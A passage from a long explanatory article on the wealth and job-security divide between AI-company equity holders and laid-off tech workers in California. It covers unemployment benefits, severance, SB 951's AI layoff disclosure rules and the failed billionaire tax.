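This is the best evidence for a class divide, but the divide is between people who got equity early in a few very successful companies and those who have lived mainly on their pay, rather than between people with and without AI skills. A recruiter who joined Anthropic in 2022 may now be much richer than an excellent machine-learning engineer at a company whose shares haven't risen. OpenAI's employees also hold very valuable equity, but it's harder for them to sell because their company is not listed. Some laid-off tech workers are rich too.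 A person who spent fifteen years at Google or Nvidia and kept the shares may have more than a recent recruit at Anthropic.

Oxfam America's Hana Ivanhoe told Fore that the people enriched by such listings were getting richer "at the expense of everyone else." The evidence for that claim is weaker. Most of the gain came from investors raising their estimates of Anthropic's future profits. If those profits come from customers who buy AI to employ fewer people, part of the gain will come from wages those customers no longer pay. But so far, direct replacement by AI seems to account for only a small share of the layoffs.

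### Job security

AI specialists don't have especially safe jobs. In China, specialists in large models were already in oversupply by late 2026. Anthropic's employees also depend on one company for their salary and most of their wealth, so a collapse in AI spending would threaten both. There are no good figures on how often AI specialists lose their jobs compared with other engineers.

Tech workers differ in how much a layoff would hurt them. Someone with $5 million in the bank can wait for the right job or retire, while an employee on an H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change visa status or leave the country.

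Ruth Milkman, a labor sociologist at the City University of New York, told the Post that tech workers were experiencing the unsteady jobs or lack of control that people in other industries had long complained about. "Low-wage workers are used to it," she said. Her point about control also applies to people who still have jobs. Some companies have included AI use in performance reviews, SUN MEDIA reports, and Meta and Amazon have tracked how much their employees use it. Anneke Buffone, a psychologist who left Meta, said that staff spent a lot of time supervising AI tools and that managers didn't want to hear about the tools' problems.

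The Georgetown University historian Joseph McCartin compared the change to the way technology transformed the auto industry. Figures from Gad Levanon of the Burning Glass Institute fit that comparison. Hours worked in the information sector have dipped since 2022, while output has grown by about 8 percent a year, or 36 percent over four years. If this continues, companies can do very well without offering their workers more security. But the sector is broader than tech, and it's unclear from its growth alone whether AI, better management or a few highly profitable firms produced the change.

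### Moving from one group to the other

By Weber's definition, the most important test of a class divide is whether people can move across it. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had more than 500 open positions in August 2026, including about 90 in sales, 47 in security, and just over 60 in AI research and engineering. A laid-off account manager like Basem Istanbouli therefore had more openings to apply for there than a machine-learning researcher did. His odds were still poor, because people across the industry wanted those jobs and Meta alone had cut 8,000 people that spring. Some candidates were paying more than $4,000 for private coaching. Aline Lerner, who runs an interview-preparation company, said this made sense for a raise of $200,000. It probably does for someone with savings, which gives an advantage to people who are already doing well.

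A job at Anthropic no longer brings the fortune it brought early employees. Someone who joins after the listing receives shares at the market price and benefits only if the price rises. For a $1 million grant to become $28.5 million, as in the earlier example, Anthropic's market value would have to grow from about $1.1 trillion to more than $30 trillion, roughly the size of the US economy. For a laid-off engineer, the nearest equivalent to joining Anthropic early is to join a much younger start-up, and most people who do that will end up with little.

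Few people who have sold some of their shares seem to fall back to the less wealthy side of the divide, because they will keep most of the money even if they lose their jobs.

Nobody has yet followed a large group of tech workers long enough to measure any of this. Oliver Raskin, who has surveyed attitudes among tech workers and has been in the industry since the late 1990s, told the Post he hoped that people who lost jobs would move into "a new wave of prosperity," as they had after earlier busts. Many did find work again after the dot-com crash, but people who lose their jobs may not recover even if the industry does. Hombert and Matray's French study found that people who had entered the industry during the dot-com boom were earning less than their peers fifteen years later.

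### Are laid-off tech workers too well off for this to be a class divide?

One objection is that someone who recently earned $500,000 and employed two nannies is a strange example of a lower class. The richest 1 percent of U.S. households own about a third of the country's personal wealth, and the poorer half own less than 3 percent, according to Federal Reserve data that SUN MEDIA cites. The average household in the top 1 percent therefore has more than 550 times as much wealth as the average household in the poorer half. Many laid-off tech workers own a home, have retirement savings and received months of severance. A janitor on the same campus has probably never had any of these, and might reasonably wonder why a program manager's layoff gets national news coverage.

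The objection is right about living standards. Laid-off engineers are not poor as a group, and most have better prospects than most other unemployed people.

But well-paid people can still depend on their next paycheck. Suppose a laid-off manager has $400,000 in savings outside a retirement account and spends $20,000 a month on a Bay Area mortgage, child care and health insurance. The money would last 20 months, and some laid-off workers in California had been searching for longer than that. The manager could cut some spending, but it's hard to quickly reduce a mortgage or the cost of caring for a disabled child. Her former husband's case shows how far a designer can fall, but not how common such falls are. Meta laid him off in 2020, long before AI could have been the reason.

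The objection also leaves out laid-off tech workers who, unlike managers at Meta, were never close to the top 1 percent. Under the broad definition, these include contractors with no equity or severance, like Elbert Nguyen, and self-taught programmers in their twenties, like Frank Uribe-Medina.

Milkman's comparison with low-wage workers also answers part of the objection. If tech workers now face the insecurity other employees have long faced, then high pay was protecting them less than they thought. By Marx's definition, they were always in the same class as janitors, since both needed an employer. Tech workers had far more money and a much better chance of finding another job, but that chance got worse in 2026.

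## What governments, employers and laid-off workers have done

A laid-off Californian can claim unemployment insurance, which pays between $40 and $450 a week, according to the state's *Employment Development Department (EDD)* page. Nearly everyone who loses a well-paid tech job gets the maximum, because earning about $11,700 in one quarter is enough to reach it. An engineer on $200,000 a year therefore gets the same benefit as an office worker on $50,000, and it replaces 12 percent of the engineer's salary. Payments last for up to 26 weeks:

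$450 × 52 ÷ 12 = $1,950 a month

$450 × 26 = $11,700 in all

The average one-bedroom apartment in Los Angeles rented for more than $2,700 a month in early 2026, according to Capital & Main, a nonprofit news publication. The maximum unemployment benefit covers at most 72 percent of that. In San Francisco, a one-bedroom rented for $4,410 a month in early December, Wang (2026) reports in *加州4城市躋身全美十大租金最高城市*. The maximum benefit covers 44 percent of that rent, and the full 26 weeks of benefits would pay for less than three months.

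San Francisco rents had risen 26 percent in a year. Anthropic's listing probably explains little of the increase, because the median rent was already above $4,000 by July (Song 2026, *San Francisco rent prices hit new records*).

Many job searches last at least as long as the benefits do. By PPIC's figures, roughly three in ten jobless Californians had already spent six months or more searching in early 2026. Charlotte Wilson Langley, a television writer in Los Angeles, told Capital & Main that she went six months without any assistance after her benefits ran out. People who quit usually have to show good cause to get benefits, and independent contractors generally aren't covered. Jacob Sandy, a software engineer in San Diego, quit in December 2023 because he suspected his employer was making staff miserable so that they would leave, and he was still out of work more than two years later.

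### Severance

For employees of large tech companies, severance is usually worth far more than unemployment insurance, though neither federal nor California law requires employers to offer it. Meta in November 2022 and Google in January 2023 offered their laid-off US staff 16 weeks of base pay plus two weeks for each year of service. Intuit's offer of 16 weeks in 2026 suggests the starting point hasn't changed much.

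Take an engineer with a salary of $170,000 who loses the job after eighteen months. On the Meta and Google terms, with one full year of service:

18 ÷ 52 × $170,000 = about $59,000

That is five times the maximum unemployment benefit. But it is based on salary alone, and an engineer with the $200,000 share grant described at the start would also forfeit $125,000 of unvested shares. Google reduced this loss by letting laid-off staff keep at least 16 weeks' worth of unvested shares.

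Companies normally require laid-off workers to give up the right to sue in exchange for severance. In a group layoff, federal law gives workers aged 40 or over at least 45 days to consider such an agreement. Contractors often get no severance, as Elbert Nguyen found at AMD.

### The program at NovaWorks

The state's main program for displaced Silicon Valley tech workers is at NovaWorks, a job center in Sunnyvale. It offers coaching, help with résumés and interviews, and some training. NovaWorks can also pay for transportation and work equipment, according to EDD's *California Awards $950,000 to Assist Laid Off Silicon Valley Technology Workers*. The help is free and can continue for a year after a person finds work, according to the City of Milpitas' *Layoff Assistance Resources* page.

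All of the $950,000 comes from the federal government. EDD first expected the grant to help "hundreds" of workers, but its *From Layoff to Moving Forward* (2026) gives a capacity of up to 2,000, or $475 per person if every place fills. In 2016 the US Labor Department approved up to $3.2 million for the same organization to help about 920 workers, or roughly $3,500 each (US Labor Department, 2017). The current grant can pay for workshops and coaching, but hardly for the year of college courses that raised displaced workers' earnings in Washington State.

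EDD offers one success story as evidence that the program works. Phil, who lost his job at a satellite company in Palo Alto in October 2024, eventually found a well-paid job at a tech company in Milpitas and credits what he learned at NovaWorks. EDD gives no placement rate. Even a low rate might not mean that the program was bad, because NovaWorks serves many people who have a hard time finding work. Among its clients aged 25 and older, 59 percent are at least 55, according to The Silicon Valley Voice.

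### New laws and failed proposals

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Would it help people already out of work? |
|---|---|---|
| New York's question about automation in layoff notices | In use since March 2025 | No, it only improves the data |
| California's SB 951, on AI in layoff notices | Signed September 30, due to take effect in January 2027 | No, it only improves the data |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, in Congress | Introduced in November 2025 | No, it would only improve the data |
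| 90 days' notice of AI layoffs in California | Legislators dropped it from SB 951 | No, only people laid off later |
| Proposition 40, a one-time tax on California billionaires | Voters rejected it in November | Indirectly, through health care and food assistance |
| Longer unemployment benefits | A suggestion from the head of the UCLA Labor Center | Yes |

### Making employers say whether AI caused a layoff

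New York added a checkbox to its WARN notices in March 2025. Employers must say whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs and, if so, name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year, and none blamed AI or automation, National Law Review reports.

Employers across the country blamed AI for tens of thousands of job cuts in 2025. Few of them may have filed notices in New York, which could help explain why no company there ticked the box for AI, but incentives probably matter more. A company can impress investors by talking about AI, but it gains nothing by ticking a box on a state form. The lack of ticked boxes is therefore weak evidence that AI played no part in New York's layoffs. *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), a State Senate bill introduced in January, would write the disclosure requirement into law.

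California's version, SB 951, requires more detail. Existing law did not require employers to say when AI was behind a layoff, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. SB 951 applies when an employer already has to file a state WARN notice and AI or other automation that replaces jobs is a substantial cause of the layoffs. The employer must put "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of the notice. It must also give the number, occupation and location of the jobs, the tasks it will automate, and the type of technology. The state's Employment Development Department will publish summaries of these notices and a statewide total every quarter.

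The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 951, which passed the Assembly 56 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 10. The summary at the top of GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) page still describes a stronger early draft, so it can easily mislead readers about what the law does. The final text is further down the page.

One weakness is that employers decide for themselves whether AI was a substantial cause, as they do in New York. But a list of occupations and automated tasks is much easier to check than a ticked box. If a company says that software now answers its support calls, the people who used to answer them will know whether that's true. However, SB 951 adds no new penalty for employers who leave AI out, so honest reporting will depend largely on employers' fear of embarrassment.

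The law also misses much of AI's likely effect. A layoff meant to offset spending on AI, like Meta's, wouldn't count unless AI was also replacing the jobs. Block's would count for employees in California. The strongest evidence of harm from AI concerns young people whom companies never hired, who don't appear in layoff notices. An earlier draft, included in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), would have required employers to tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for a job because of AI, with fines of up to $500 a day if they didn't. The final law only calls for EDD to report on AI and hiring by January 2028.

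A federal bill from Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Mark Warner would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off because of AI and how many positions they had left unfilled. This would create the first official national data series on the subject, though it would rely on self-reporting.

### Longer notice before a layoff

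SB 951 began as a much more ambitious bill. The draft before the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement (2026) in April required 90 days' notice of layoffs due to AI, instead of the usual 60, and barred employers from dismissing the affected workers during that period. It also gave those workers the first chance to bid for other jobs at the company. The notice period was down to 60 days by the time of the Senate floor analysis (California Legislature, 2026), and the final law also dropped the right to bid.

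An extra month on the payroll is worth more than it sounds. For the engineer on $170,000:

$170,000 × 30 ÷ 365 = about $14,000

This is more than six months of the maximum unemployment benefit. A worker on an H-1B visa would also gain a month to find a sponsor.

The usual objection to longer notice is its cost to employers, but requiring it only for AI layoffs has a worse problem, because it gives companies a reason to hide AI's role. An employer could save $14 million in salaries by calling a layoff of 1,000 such engineers "restructuring". The obvious fix is to require 90 days' notice for every mass layoff, whatever the cause. New York already does this, with some exceptions (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*).

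### The tax on billionaires

Proposition 40 would have charged California's billionaires a one-time tax of 5 percent of their net worth. It would have applied to people who lived in the state on January 1, 2026, based on their wealth on December 31. The rate would have risen from zero at $1 billion to the full 5 percent at $1.1 billion, according to the Hoover Institution's *CA Decides*. Because the rate applied to the whole fortune, a person with $1.1 billion would have owed $55 million. Nine-tenths of the revenue would have gone to health care, and the rest to education, food aid and administration.

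SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, the union behind California's proposed tax on billionaires' wealth, wanted to replace federal health funding that the state was losing. Senator Bernie Sanders and Ro Khanna, whose congressional district includes much of Silicon Valley, supported the measure. Governor Gavin Newsom, Planned Parenthood and the California Medical Association opposed it. ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026) reports that opponents raised about ten times as much money as supporters. Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave more than $100 million to the main opposition committee.

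Opponents mainly argued that billionaires would leave and stop paying California income tax. Supporters replied that the residency date had already passed, so leaving would not avoid the one-time tax. But billionaires who owe it could still leave and pay no California income tax in future years. The California Budget & Policy Center's *Billionaire Tax Explained* also warned that the January residency date would probably face a court challenge.

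Estimates of how much the tax would raise varied widely. Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026) cites a paper co-written by one of the measure's drafters, which put the revenue at about $100 billion. A Hoover Institution paper put it at $30 billion, with a net loss to the state of $38.9 billion after counting lost income tax.

Some of the gap comes from billionaires who had already left. *Only 6 billionaires left California over its proposed wealth tax* (Munis, 2026) reported that six of the state's 214 billionaires had left in time to avoid the tax, and that together they would have owed $27 billion. Subtracting that from $100 billion leaves $73 billion, so Hoover must have expected the state to lose much more in other ways.

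The net loss is harder to reconcile with the drafters' figures. To turn $30 billion of revenue into a loss of $38.9 billion, the state would have to lose income tax worth $68.9 billion. The drafters' paper estimated that all of California's billionaires together pay about $3.2 billion a year:

$68.9 billion ÷ $3.2 billion = 21.5 years

On that estimate, every billionaire would have to leave for more than two decades. Hoover's result therefore depends on either a much higher estimate of the income tax billionaires pay or losses that last a very long time. The Legislative Analyst's Office, whose view was closer to the drafters', expected the measure to raise tens of billions of dollars and thought the continuing loss of income tax might be less than $1 billion a year.

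Anthropic's seven founders would have owed about $6.8 billion in tax on their shares at the November 24 price, if they were California residents on January 1 and the price held until the end of the year. They have pledged to give most of those shares away. Nearly all of the company's other employees would have owed nothing, because they have less than $1 billion. The tax would have done little to narrow the gap between AI specialists and laid-off tech workers, though it would have narrowed the gap between a few founders and everyone else.

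As of November 9, with votes still being counted, 52.9 percent of voters had rejected the tax. Voters also passed Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on financial assets and other personal property. It led by only 2.6 points when the Associated Press called it, according to Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026). Billionaires spent $159 million on the campaign for Proposition 42, which Newsom endorsed, according to *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026). The tax's supporters say they may try again in 2028, but they would now also have to change the state constitution. Newsom prefers a federal minimum tax on people worth more than $100 million, which they couldn't avoid by moving to Nevada.

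The same voters approved a tax on high incomes, according to LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026). An income tax applies to many more AI specialists than a tax on billionaires could, because the shares they receive usually count as wages.

San Francisco's voters had rejected a smaller measure in June. The city already taxed companies with highly paid executives, based on how the executives' pay compared with that of the company's San Francisco staff. The proposal would have raised the rates and compared executive pay with that of the whole workforce instead, bringing in $250 million to $300 million a year, according to Fox Business' *San Francisco voters reject tax hike targeting companies with highly paid executives*. Mayor Daniel Lurie argued that it would drive employers away.

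### What organizing has achieved

SB 951 is the clearest recent result of union pressure in California, even in its weakened form. But the California Federation of Labor Unions represents workers in many industries, and most of the state's software engineers don't belong to a union.

Tech workers have also pressed employers directly. In January 2025, more than 1,000 Google employees signed a petition asking the company to offer voluntary buyouts before compulsory layoffs and to guarantee severance. Google offered buyouts to staff in its Android and devices division later that month. The petition may have contributed to the offer, although Google could already have been planning it.

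Former Twitter employees sued for $500 million, arguing that the company's severance plan had promised at least two months' pay and that Twitter had given people one month or nothing. A judge dismissed the case in 2024, but the company agreed to settle in August 2025, while an appeal was pending. The terms are not public. Lawsuits like this can help laid-off workers if they have a written promise to enforce and have not signed away the right to sue.

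Union contracts mostly protect people who are still employed. About 300 video game testers at ZeniMax, which Microsoft owns, won a contract in 2025 with a 13.5 percent raise and protections related to the use of AI. A contract can also give laid-off members the right to return when jobs reopen, but that helps little if the employer has stopped hiring. Groups like (un)PTO offer unemployed people introductions and companionship, but these groups have no employer to bargain with.

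### Help for people who are still looking

Saba Waheed, director of the UCLA Labor Center, told Capital & Main that the state could reuse two pandemic measures, longer unemployment benefits and a ban on evictions. Another 13 weeks of the maximum benefit would give a laid-off worker $5,850. The federal government also added $600 a week to benefits for part of 2020. The same supplement today would raise the maximum to $1,050 a week, or $4,550 a month, just enough to rent a one-bedroom apartment in San Francisco.

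Money is the biggest obstacle to a permanent increase in unemployment benefits. California's unemployment fund borrowed billions of dollars from the federal government during the pandemic, and an increase would probably require higher payroll taxes on employers. Longer benefits can also lead people to search less urgently. That objection is weaker when the state has nearly two unemployed people for every opening, because someone who searches harder may just get a job that another applicant would have gotten. An eviction ban costs the state little, but tenants still owe the rent afterward, and landlords go without that income in the meantime.

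Misty McAfee, a 55-year-old marketing strategist in Los Angeles, had applied for 736 jobs in seven months and gotten one interview. She emailed Newsom, Khanna, Los Angeles Mayor Karen Bass and two other politicians to ask what the plan was for people like her. McAfee writes that only Bass's office replied, with an automated list of employment resources, and that the link she clicked didn't work.
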